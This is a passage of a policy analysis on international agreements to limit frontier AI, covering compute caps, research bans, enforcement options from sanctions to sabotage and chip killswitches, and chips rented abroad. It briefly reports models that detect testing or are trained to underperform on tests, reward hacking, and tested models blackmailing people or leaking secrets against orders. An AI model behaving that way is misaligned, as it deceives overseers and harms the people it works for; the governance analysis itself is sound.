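| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warned that developers would learn to game the measure, and that limiting only pre-training could push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Flawed rewards can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what its developers want.

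Kaplan would have developers test finished models' general capabilities and their ability to evade monitoring, and track how much AI was speeding up research. External auditors would work inside the companies. Developers would also wait before using a new frontier model internally to build its successor.

These measures track the danger better than FLOP does, but they would be harder to use in an agreement between rivals. An inspector can compare a planned training run with a FLOP limit before it starts, whereas a capability test comes after the model exists, when someone may already have copied it. The tests are also becoming less informative. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some models can tell when they are being tested,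 and a government that wanted to keep a model could train it to do badly on the tests. Nobody running a secret project would submit its model for testing. Capability tests could show that a threshold had become too high, but inspectors would still need to count chips.

Another option is to limit how much computing goes into improving AI, whatever the size of each training run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes an example in which a company cuts the share of its computing used for capabilities research from 66% to 20%, and uses 51% to serve customers. Companies would log every job, and auditors would check the logs. Dean and Larsen consider basic logs too easy to falsify, but think extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat.

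Capping the share of a company's computing power that goes to capabilities research would slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as the training of bigger models. But a fixed percentage allows more research as the company's total computing power grows. If the total grew 3.3-fold, 20% of it would equal 66% of the original amount. Auditors would also have to decide what counts as capabilities research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) accept that the boundary is too fuzzy to define perfectly, and would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI.

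### Restricting the research itself

The draft treaties try to keep a limit on computing power effective for longer by restricting some of the research that weakens it. The companion draft covers research on better training methods, better chips and approaches to AI other than machine learning. Officials would decide which of this research to monitor and which to forbid. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the forbidden work.

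Scher guesses that criminal penalties, stigma and the loss of investment would cut the effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its previous level, though he calls this speculative. If a tenth of the effort produced a tenth of the progress, the drop from 100,000 chips to 10,000 would take about 13 years instead of 15 months. If it still produced a third of the progress, because the remaining researchers were unusually good or had help from AI, the drop would take just under four years.

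Scher lists 28 methods for checking that the research has stopped, though some only make violations less likely. At known AI companies, software could scan all the code and report only signs of forbidden work, so that inspectors needn't see the rest. Resident auditors could watch the company, as inspectors do at American nuclear power plants. Researchers could register their plans in advance, which would prevent accidental violations and make deliberate ones harder to excuse. Scher would rely mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find secret projects.

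One of the most useful checks would be for inspectors at declared data centres to compare the code for each big training run, before it starts, with methods known before the treaty and ask about anything new. Suppose a government discovers a better training method on a small hidden cluster. It needs a large cluster to get the full benefit, and the largest ones are under inspection. The government could still use the discovery on its hidden chips, but not at the sites with the most computing power.

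Small hidden clusters are the hardest problem. Scher cites a study by Barnett, which found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic advances behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100 chips. The draft treaty would let anyone keep 16 chips unmonitored. Monitoring researchers partly makes up for this, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. But once AI systems can do the research, a secret project needs chips and a copied model, but no experts who might reveal it. Scher thinks monitoring AI systems would at least raise fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring people.

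Many of the methods would intrude on people who had done nothing wrong. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' work computers, review of papers before publication, lie detectors and sting operations. He warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that even well-meaning officials could damage unrelated work.

The United States has restricted research before. Its atomic energy law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it. It is unsettled whether this violates the constitutional right to free speech, because in 1979 the government dropped a case against a magazine that wanted to publish the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb. Nuclear weapons are also a narrow subject, whereas the AI restrictions would cover methods that researchers use in medicine and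 many other fields, and could apply to a student with a few chips. The companion draft allows exemptions for areas such as medical technology and self-driving cars if two thirds of its council agree, but scientists would need permission for work that previously required none.

That is a serious drawback, and it depends partly on how long the restrictions last. Researchers and governments may accept a few years of emergency restrictions more readily than permanent ones.

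### When should the limit end?

Most proposals for limiting AI expect the limit to end eventually, but few explain how. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None of these treaties set conditions for ending once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mostly cover states that want to leave early.

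Finke assumes a cap on the computing power used for training, which the parties raise in steps, and compares several conditions for raising it. A fixed date is easy to verify, but the dangers may be just as great when it arrives, and developers can spend the months before it preparing to race. A period without AI accidents would be weak evidence that stronger models were safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident. A council of experts could judge whether safety research had advanced far enough, but there is no agreed test for that.

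Finke therefore recommends a limit of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the limit by two years or let it lapse. A state could withdraw with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as a country outside the treaty suddenly beginning to catch up. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months, so a longer notice period could let the outsider overtake members while they waited to withdraw.

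If the computing needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year, it would fall nearly 8,000-fold over five years. Even at twofold a year, it would fall 32-fold. A fixed cap would therefore loosen in effect long before the new organisation had agreed on when to relax it. Finke acknowledges that a cap on computing wouldn't stop AI from improving, so a five-year term makes sense only if the parties also lower the cap or slow the research.

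The terms for ending a limit also affect who will accept it. Governments' views of AI may change quickly, so Finke expects them to prefer an agreement they can leave. A state that expects AI to make its economy grow much faster has more to lose from a permanent limit. Governments that weigh the risks differently from the experts might refuse to join if the experts could decide alone, so Finke would have the organisation propose conditions and the parties approve them. But an easy exit makes the agreement less valuable to the other side, which has to plan for its rival leaving at four months' notice.

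A condition for ending a limit can also give one country control over when it ends. Scher and colleagues would lift their ban only after several conditions were met, including the creation of an internationally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. If that project needed a particular country's participation, the country could keep the ban in force by refusing to join. A government that was behind in AI might welcome that power, but the leading country would have a reason not to sign the agreement.

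## What could be done to a state that breaks the agreement?

A government can respond to a broken treaty without a court's permission. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article on AI agents and international law, describes two kinds of response. A state may do things that are unfriendly but legal, such as breaking off diplomatic relations. If another state has wronged it, it may also do things that would normally be illegal, such as suspending its own treaty obligations or imposing sanctions that violate a trade agreement. The hard part is finding a response that hurts the violator enough, and soon enough, without hurting the responding state more than it will accept.

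| Response | Who acts | How soon it bites | Cost to the punisher | Could it move the US or China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer inspection | The agreement's council | Days | Small | Only if the accused lets inspectors in |
| Publicity | Any government | Days to years | May reveal how it found out | Rarely, and slowly |
| Ending one's own restraint | The other power | Months | Loses the benefits of the agreement | Yes, if the violator still fears a race |
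| Loss of market access | Each government, for its own market | Months | Lost trade | A little |
| Sanctions | Many governments together | Years | Lost trade, retaliation | On lesser matters |
| Cutting off chips and chip-making tools | A few supplier countries | Years, because old chips keep working | Lost sales | Could slow China, but hardly the US |
| Sabotage | One intelligence service | Hours, after long preparation | Retaliation | Could delay a project |
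| Force | One or more armed forces | Hours | Possible nuclear war | The threat is hard to believe |

### From a question to an air strike

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets out the most complete series of steps. A government that suspects another of cheating first asks for an explanation. The accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the answer isn't good enough, the accuser can go to the Executive Council. The council can demand more monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions".

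These actions include hacking a project to sabotage it, seizing its chips and bombing its hardware. Except in emergencies, governments must first try milder measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A government that attacks has to announce what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop. It may not annex territory or overthrow the other government. The remaining members promise neither to retaliate nor to treat the attack as aggression. Most treaties don't state such threats, but Scher and colleagues think stating them makes them more effective and harder to abuse.

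These steps would work much less well against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, because either could veto a council finding that it had cheated. The draft partly solves this by letting a member take Protective Actions without the council's approval. The council reviews the attack afterwards, but an attacker with a veto can block a finding that it went too far. The promise not to retaliate is also doubtful, because a government that had already broken the treaty's main promise and had just lost a data centre to a missile would have little reason to keep this one.

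In the companion draft from If Anyone Builds It, a 15-member council decides most matters by majority vote, so it could rule against the United States or China. But it would need other governments to carry out any punishment.

An appeal to the Security Council wouldn't help if a permanent member broke the agreement. The council can order every UN member to impose sanctions, and it can authorise force, but either decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto it. The UN Charter makes a party to a dispute abstain when the council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. A permanent member can therefore veto sanctions or force against itself, and it can also veto any change to this rule.

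### Four attempts to punish a violator

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and banned it from having an air force. The other parties knew that Germany was breaking the treaty but, according to Dodge and Hochberg, lacked the political will to stop it. In March 1935 Hitler announced an air force and conscription. Britain protested, but three months later it signed an agreement that let Germany build a much larger navy than Versailles allowed.

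France tried severe enforcement in 1923, when it occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, over unpaid reparations. The occupation was costly and divided France from Britain, which made French governments reluctant to try again. Germany would have been easiest to coerce in the 1920s, while its army was weak, but its violations then seemed too minor to justify a war. An AI agreement could have the same problem. Few governments would risk a confrontation over a hundred undeclared chips, and by the time there were 100,000, the violator might be close to breakout.

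North Korea's exit from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how little a withdrawal clause can do. The treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in 1993 and suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect. When it left in January 2003, it claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. The United Nations doesn't recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, according to Finke, but North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council responded with sanctions, and North Korea kept building weapons.

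Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice. During that time it must hand over or permanently disable its larger chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it leaves, other countries may still attack any dangerous AI project it starts. A small country that depends on imported chips might accept these terms under pressure, but a great power leaving to build superintelligence would hardly give up the chips it needs.

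Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, in February 2023. It blamed American support for Ukraine and refused to share data or admit inspectors, but said it would stay within the treaty's numerical limits. The United States replied by withholding its own data and refusing Russian inspectors. This was legal, easy and quick, but inspections had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026. Losing the right to inspect American missiles was a weak punishment because Russia had already decided it could do without those inspections.

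Sanctions worked better on Iran, at least for a while. The Security Council imposed several rounds of sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on it in return for relief from most of them. Iran had no veto, and the United States, China and Russia had all voted for the sanctions, but it still took more than eight years from the first round to reach a deal. The United States abandoned the deal in 2018 and brought back its own sanctions, and Iran later exceeded the limits. Sanctions can get a government to comply only if it believes that complying will end them.

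### What could move a great power?

Great powers sometimes give way to pressure. In 1983 the United States found an illegal Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk by satellite. It complained about the radar for years, and made its removal a condition of a new treaty on strategic weapons. In 1989 the Soviet Union admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. But this took six years, and Gorbachev wanted good relations with the West much more than an unfinished radar.

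Economic pressure can work faster. In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Three weeks later the United States agreed to suspend an expansion of its own export controls for a year, and China suspended its new controls in return. But neither government had to give up anything it considered vital. It would be much harder to get a state to give up a secret AI project that its leaders expected to determine the balance of power for the rest of the century.

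The United States also already imposes some of the economic penalties it could otherwise hold back for a violation. It can't punish China by cutting off its best chips if it doesn't sell them to China anyway. Market access has a similar problem. Dodge and Hochberg note that OpenAI already bars customers in China, though some kept using its models through Microsoft's cloud service. An agreement could relax these restrictions for as long as China complied, which would give China something to lose. But if China cheated, it would keep the chips it had already bought.

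Smaller violators are much easier to coerce. They have no veto and can't make their own advanced chips, and many depend on trade with the United States or China. Scher and colleagues think that a coalition led by both could bring in most other countries or suppress their AI projects. North Korea withstood pressure partly because China, its main trading partner, didn't want it to collapse. A small country that threatened both the United States and China would struggle to find such a protector, unless Russia stepped in. The coalition would need to act early, because cutting off supplies doesn't disable the chips a country already has.

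If the United States or China broke the agreement, the main penalty would be that the other would start racing again. Finke assumes that without shared control over each other's chips, great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. That seems too pessimistic, because a government that values its rival's restraint also has a strong material reason to comply.

The threat to resume racing is strongest when the honest side can restart quickly because its chips are still installed and its engineers still employed. But a state that cheats can also use its chips and engineers to advance quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world got rid of its AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to build what it needed. Other countries would then have plenty of time to intervene, but neither rival could threaten a rapid return to the race.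 Scher and colleagues would keep the chips so that existing AI services could continue.

The draft by Scher and colleagues nevertheless makes it hard to threaten to race. A party that wanted to withdraw because its rival had cheated would still have to give 12 months' notice and give up its large clusters. That makes sense if you believe, as they do, that a race to superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Threatening to race would then mean threatening suicide, so they rely on confiscation, sabotage and force instead. Governments that are less worried would probably want an easier way to withdraw, and would see the right to resume development as their main protection.

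### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different form of deterrence. They argue that any superpower would threaten to wreck a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into permanent dominance. Since each side could do this to the other, in their view neither would try to build superintelligence alone. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

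The threats would escalate, starting with covert sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives examples including cyberattacks, secretly corrupting a model and, at the extreme, destroying data centres or the chip supply chain. States have carried out similar sabotage before. The Allies sabotaged Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, and the United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy Iranian centrifuges.

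Critics say it isn't clear what would trigger an attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, as Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. A state could move towards superintelligence in steps each too small to justify a missile strike. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) replies that this line comes very late, and that the speed-up from using AI in research increases smoothly, with no obvious moment to object.

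*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and although the exact line is untested, nobody has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice a national blackout, but a foreign government would struggle to tell whether AI systems were doing 70% of a company's research or all of it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe than MAIM's supporters admit.

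It is also uncertain how much damage sabotage would do. Developers who notice a corrupted training run can go back to an earlier saved copy. Chips are spread over many sites, and companies can rebuild a data centre or move the work elsewhere. MIRI says that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. In the war games it describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both carried on at a slower pace. The games suggest that an attack can succeed without ending the race, but this is weak evidence because the players were imagining how well sabotage would work.

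Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise a more basic objection. A state loses its AI project whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and is attacked, so it may as well risk defiance. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a defiant state would also have to spend heavily on protecting its project and would face further escalation. This strengthens the deterrent, but a government that expected to dominate the world would probably accept the loss of some expensive facilities.

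More severe threats are harder to believe. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the first Trump administration said it might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Better defences could make the problem worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

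Hendrycks and Khoja say that many of these complaints are really about the race, because rivals would be tempted to attack each other's projects even without a doctrine for it. They have a point, since great powers have sometimes started preventive wars when they feared that a rival was about to overtake them, as *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) would respond to that danger by making the AI ecosystem more resilient rather than leaving AI projects open to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja warn, however, that heavily protecting AI projects could look like an escalation.

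MAIM looks weak as a replacement for an agreement, because each side would have to guess what would provoke the other and what the other was doing. An agreement could help with both by setting a clear limit and letting inspectors check compliance. MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or the data centres that concentrate them, where a violation is easier to see. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect deterrence to lead to agreements, because wary rivals are unlikely to accept a halt unless someone can detect and stop violations.

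The threat of sabotage can also interfere with verification. A list of declared data centres helps inspectors, but it could also help a saboteur choose targets. The more a government fears sabotage, the more reason it has to hide its chips or spread them out, which makes it harder to verify that it is complying.

### Penalties that need no later decision

All these responses require a government to take a risk after it discovers a violation, and the violator may bet that the government won't. The parties could instead agree on devices that restrict a violator automatically, or with very little effort.

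Scher and colleagues suggest deterring countries from leaving the agreement by making AI chips that need regular permission to keep working. Each chip would need a new digital licence every month, for example, approved by several countries. If one of them refused, the chip would stop. A state that had just received a 30-day licence could still perform 10^26 operations on 100,000 H100-class chips before they stopped, while a seven-day licence would allow about a quarter of that.

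They also suggest "mutual killswitches", which would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's large clusters. Unlike a licence, which stops a chip unless everyone keeps approving it, a killswitch does nothing until someone uses it, so a missed deadline is less likely to set it off. But the injured government still has to choose to act, and must expect its own chips to be shut down in return.

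Neither device is ready, since current chips aren't secure against a state. Scher and colleagues describe remote controls as being at an early stage. An owner might refuse to install the necessary software. Locks built into new chips wouldn't affect the millions of chips already in use, including any that a government has hidden.

Two simpler measures need less new technology. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so operators could link their chips with slow cables. This would let them serve users but make large training runs impractical. Inspectors would have to make sure nobody replaced the cables, and better methods of training over slow connections could weaken the limit. The parties could also put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner broke the agreement. Countries already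 host foreign-owned data centres, but the United States and China would have to find hosts that both trusted to confiscate either side's data centres.

The main political obstacle is that a state would have to let a rival turn off its AI chips. If the state's hospitals, banks and armed forces depend on AI, the rival could use this power as a weapon at the start of a war, or threaten to use it in a trade dispute. A hacker might also find a way to turn off the chips. If both sides turned off each other's chips, the country with more chips would lose more, which gives the United States a particular reason to object.

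Better design could reduce this fear, but each change would also weaken enforcement. A licence could require approval from any three of five countries, so that no single rival could shut down the chips, but then a violator with three allies among the five could keep its chips running. The system could cover only the largest training clusters and leave hospitals' chips alone, but a violator could then move its work to the exempt chips. A temporary shutdown would be easier to forgive than a permanent one after a false alarm, but because it is milder, it would also deter less.

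*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building the restriction into the AI systems themselves. AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) would obey their government except when an order would violate a particular treaty. For example, an agent would refuse a minister's order to help set up a forbidden training run. The article argues that this could reduce the need for intrusive inspections and help states make lasting promises, such as a promise to share the economic benefits of AI with a country that has fallen behind.

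If a secret project relied on AI agents for most of its research, their refusal to work on it could matter a great deal. The article cites evidence that machines are more likely than humans to cooperate when someone asks them to cheat. An ordinary AI agent also has no career to protect and is less likely than a person to report a violation to the press. Agents that follow the treaty would remove some of the advantage a violator gains by using AI instead of people.

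Training AI agents to follow a treaty is so far mostly a concept. Developers already train models to follow written principles, and Scale AI has marketed a military model trained partly on the laws of war, but such training isn't fully reliable. In tests, leading models have blackmailed people or leaked secrets, often after explicit orders not to. The agents would also have to interpret disputed treaty language, and a government could instruct them in small steps that each looked innocent. A state determined to cheat could use a model not trained to follow the treaty, so inspectors would still have to check which models it was running.

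A government would be less nervous about treaty-following AI agents than about a killswitch, because its rival couldn't use the agents to turn anything off. But it might still worry that someone had trained its agents to favour the rival's reading of the treaty.

### A penalty that comes too late

Even the draft treaty's short deadlines are long compared with a small training run. Suppose another country becomes suspicious on the day a hidden site with 10,000 H100s starts work. The accused country has five days to explain itself, and by then the site has performed 1.7 times the permitted number of operations. If the council then orders an inspection at once and the host uses its full 24 hours to let inspectors in, the site reaches about twice the limit. A dispute in the council could take much longer. The deadlines are better suited to a run of 10^26 operations, which would take the same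 site more than nine months.

Governments could save time by deciding on their response in advance. Wagman suggests that they agree on warning signs, such as an unusual rise in computing or a sharp increase in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and on which kinds of development would then slow down or stop. The first response could also be easy to reverse. If a declared site had to switch off its chips while inspectors investigated, any violation there would be halted, and the site would lose a few days of computing if the alarm was false. This wouldn't work at a hidden site, because the other side would have to find the chips before it could stop them.

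Once a model exists, its owner can copy the weights to ordinary storage drives and keep them anywhere. Confiscating chips would limit how many copies the owner could run, and sanctions might discourage another attempt, but neither would take the model away. Inspectors also can't confirm that a government has deleted its last copy of a model the way they can confirm that a missile has been destroyed, by watching workers cut it up.

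## Could agreements stop AI work from moving to places with laxer rules?

A country that never signed an agreement can host AI work the agreement forbids without violating it. Developers can take advantage of this by moving the company, training models abroad, renting foreign chips over the internet, or releasing a model from a country that permits it. Governments can also loosen their own rules to attract developers. Companies have done some of this on a large scale, but mostly to get around export controls and investment rules. There is much less evidence that safety rules drive AI work away, partly because few countries have had rules strict enough to be worth escaping.

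### Moving the company, or only the work

The best-documented move is that of Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), by mid-2025 Manus had replaced its Beijing structure with a Cayman holding company and a Singapore operating company, and had moved its headquarters and about 40 core engineers, out of 120 staff, to Singapore. The founders wanted Western investors and a profitable sale, both hard for a Chinese company to get. They sold Manus to Meta for $2 billion that December, but Beijing blocked the deal and in April ordered the companies to undo it (Ang, 2026, *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore*). RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, explains that Beijing cares whether the value of a company that has moved abroad still depends on Chinese talent, research or data.

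OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also opened laboratories in Singapore, but companies there mainly cite customers and engineers as reasons for being there. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes OpenAI's warning that AI development will shift to places with minimal oversight, along with industry testimony about founders leaving for Dubai or the United States. These warnings come from companies that would benefit from lighter rules, so they are weak evidence that anyone has left.

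Training abroad is much better documented. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, have trained models in Southeast Asia so that they could use Nvidia chips they couldn't import, according to Asia Financial's *Nvidia's Biggest Chinese Buyer Can No Longer Use Its Chips For AI*. They usually lease the data centres from non-Chinese owners. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that they also applied to put 1.12 million of Nvidia's H200 chips in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but the US Commerce Department returned the applications without acting on them.

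A company can also rent chips by the hour or the year without leasing a building. Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026) describes how the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre, and how Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000. Most people assumed such rentals were legal until November 2026. Since 2023 American rules had barred shipping advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but they didn't specify whether renting out the chips' computing power counted. The Commerce Department now says such rentals had always counted, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

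The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China rents the equivalent of 1 million H100s abroad, or 22% of a total supply of 4.6 million. It expects this to grow to 2.8 million out of 8.8 million, or 32%, by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. ChinaTalk also estimates that about a fifth of the supply is rented, but says rented chips provide a third of the computing that China can use to train its most advanced models, because they sit in larger clusters. In April, it estimated that rented chips made up more than a third of the total. An earlier count, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, lists remote access as one of the two biggest unknowns. The exact share is uncertain, but on any of these estimates renting is far more important than companies relocating.

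Cases of developers releasing a model from a laxer country are harder to identify. There is little evidence that developers set up foreign subsidiaries to release models they couldn't release at home. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, and that developers had made over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. But these laboratories publish from their own country, so they haven't moved any work.

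### Did Europe loosen its rules to compete?

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. The duties were to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and toys. One stated goal of the delay was to make Europe more competitive, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*. The US government had also complained about the Act. The EU may have loosened its rules for fear of losing business.

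There are two other explanations for the EU's delay. According to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*, the European Commission said the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. The IT lawyer Joerg Heidrich thought the original date was practically impossible to meet. Companies may also have lobbied successfully without threatening to leave. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, cites campaign groups' finding that 69% of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations.

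Competition alone doesn't explain the details of the changes well. The Act applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, so the delay helps them as much as it helps their European rivals. The EU also kept most of its labelling duties and added a ban on apps that create fake nude images. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. Unfinished standards are probably enough to explain the delay, while worries about competitiveness made it easier to accept. In any case, the high-risk duties cover particular uses of AI, so the delay is weak evidence about whether governments would compete to host frontier training.

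The delay did give companies a way to avoid the high-risk rules without leaving Europe, which is to sell their systems early. The rules don't apply to systems already on the market when they take effect, unless someone later changes those systems substantially. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, told Soares that software used in hiring and sold before 2 December 2027 might stay outside the rules indefinitely.

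Governments also compete in ways that don't involve lax rules. Singapore advertises stability and predictability, and in January 2026 it committed 1 billion Singapore dollars to AI infrastructure and capabilities. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) cites research showing that competition between regulators can raise standards.

### What keeps AI work where it is

A government with a large market can impose its rules on anyone who wants to sell there. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) notes that some people see the AI Act's reach over foreign companies as an attempt to stop developers from escaping it by relocating. According to Lawfare, China requires any company to register before offering generative AI to the Chinese public. But control over market access gives a government no leverage over a developer that sells only elsewhere, or that trains a dangerous model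 and keeps it for internal use.

Few places have the chips and electricity for frontier training. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites Epoch AI estimates that the United States had about 70% of the world's AI computing power in 2025 and China about 15%. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) calculates that the largest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. A small country can't afford to spend that much, but it can host chips that others own. Sites in Johor in Malaysia and Batam in Indonesia whose tenants are probably Chinese added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. Three sites in Johor hold roughly 94% of the computing power that Epoch AI tracks at overseas sites linked to Chinese tenants. A haven can grow very quickly, but it is easy to find and its supply is easy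 to cut off.

Staff are harder to move than computing work. The head of revenue at a data company told Ang that researchers at some of its Chinese customers can't leave the country without telling the government. If a company rents foreign chips, its engineers can stay at home and only the data goes abroad. A treaty that relied on companies' reluctance to relocate would therefore not prevent the cheapest way to avoid strict rules.

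### Washington's rule on rented chips

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on chips that foreigners use through data centres in third countries (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies access to more computing than about 750 H100s provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers companies from Russia, Iran and other restricted countries.

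A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the company itself is in Singapore. Linked data centres count as one, and those already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also applies when a data centre trains models for Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Otherwise a developer could avoid the rule by paying a foreign firm to do the training. Chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil need a licence regardless of who will use them, unless the buyer is American and the exporter reports the shipment.

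Because the rule depends on the chips and the customer's parent company, a Chinese developer can't escape it by moving its work from Malaysia to another foreign country. It can still rent chips inside the United States, though, as The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions* notes. The rule also exempts computing used only to recommend videos, products and the like. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, and officials may struggle to check which of its chips are used to recommend videos and which are used to train models. WilmerHale also raises a legal doubt about the rule, because the department used to advise that its export rules didn't cover the service of providing computing capacity, and it supported a bill to change the law.

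The threshold is also too high for the strictest treaties. 750 H100s running at 40% of their top speed would take about 39 days to exceed the 10^24 FLOP cap proposed by Scher and colleagues. A developer might also rent slightly less than the threshold from each of several unconnected data centres.

Even so, the rule could have a large effect. ChinaTalk's model suggests that each tenth of China's rented computing that the rule stops would delay the growth of its frontier computing by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in the article's title would therefore require stopping about half. The delay in Chinese models' capabilities would probably be shorter, because their developers can learn from American models. Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and that the company's training timelines would probably slip, according to Hürriyet Daily News'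 *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. The effect depends heavily on whether the Commerce Department enforces the rule, and ChinaTalk doubts that it will.

The United States did all this without the host countries' agreement, and has said it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. But those countries have a lot to lose. The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* reports an estimate by the investment firm Natixis that 32% of live data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has links to China, or 63% if every unidentified tenant is Chinese. Malaysia has recorded 385.7 billion ringgit of data-centre investment since 2021, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. Tan warns that rules like these may push host countries towards Chinese chips. A lasting agreement would have to give them a reason to cooperate.

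### Refrigerators, banks and taxes

Other international agreements have dealt with countries that could profit by staying out. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the CFCs used in refrigerators. Countries outside it could have taken over production. The protocol therefore required its members to stop importing these chemicals from non-members, and later to stop exporting the chemicals to them and buying products containing CFCs from them. A non-member that proved it met the same limits could trade as if it had joined. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for it.

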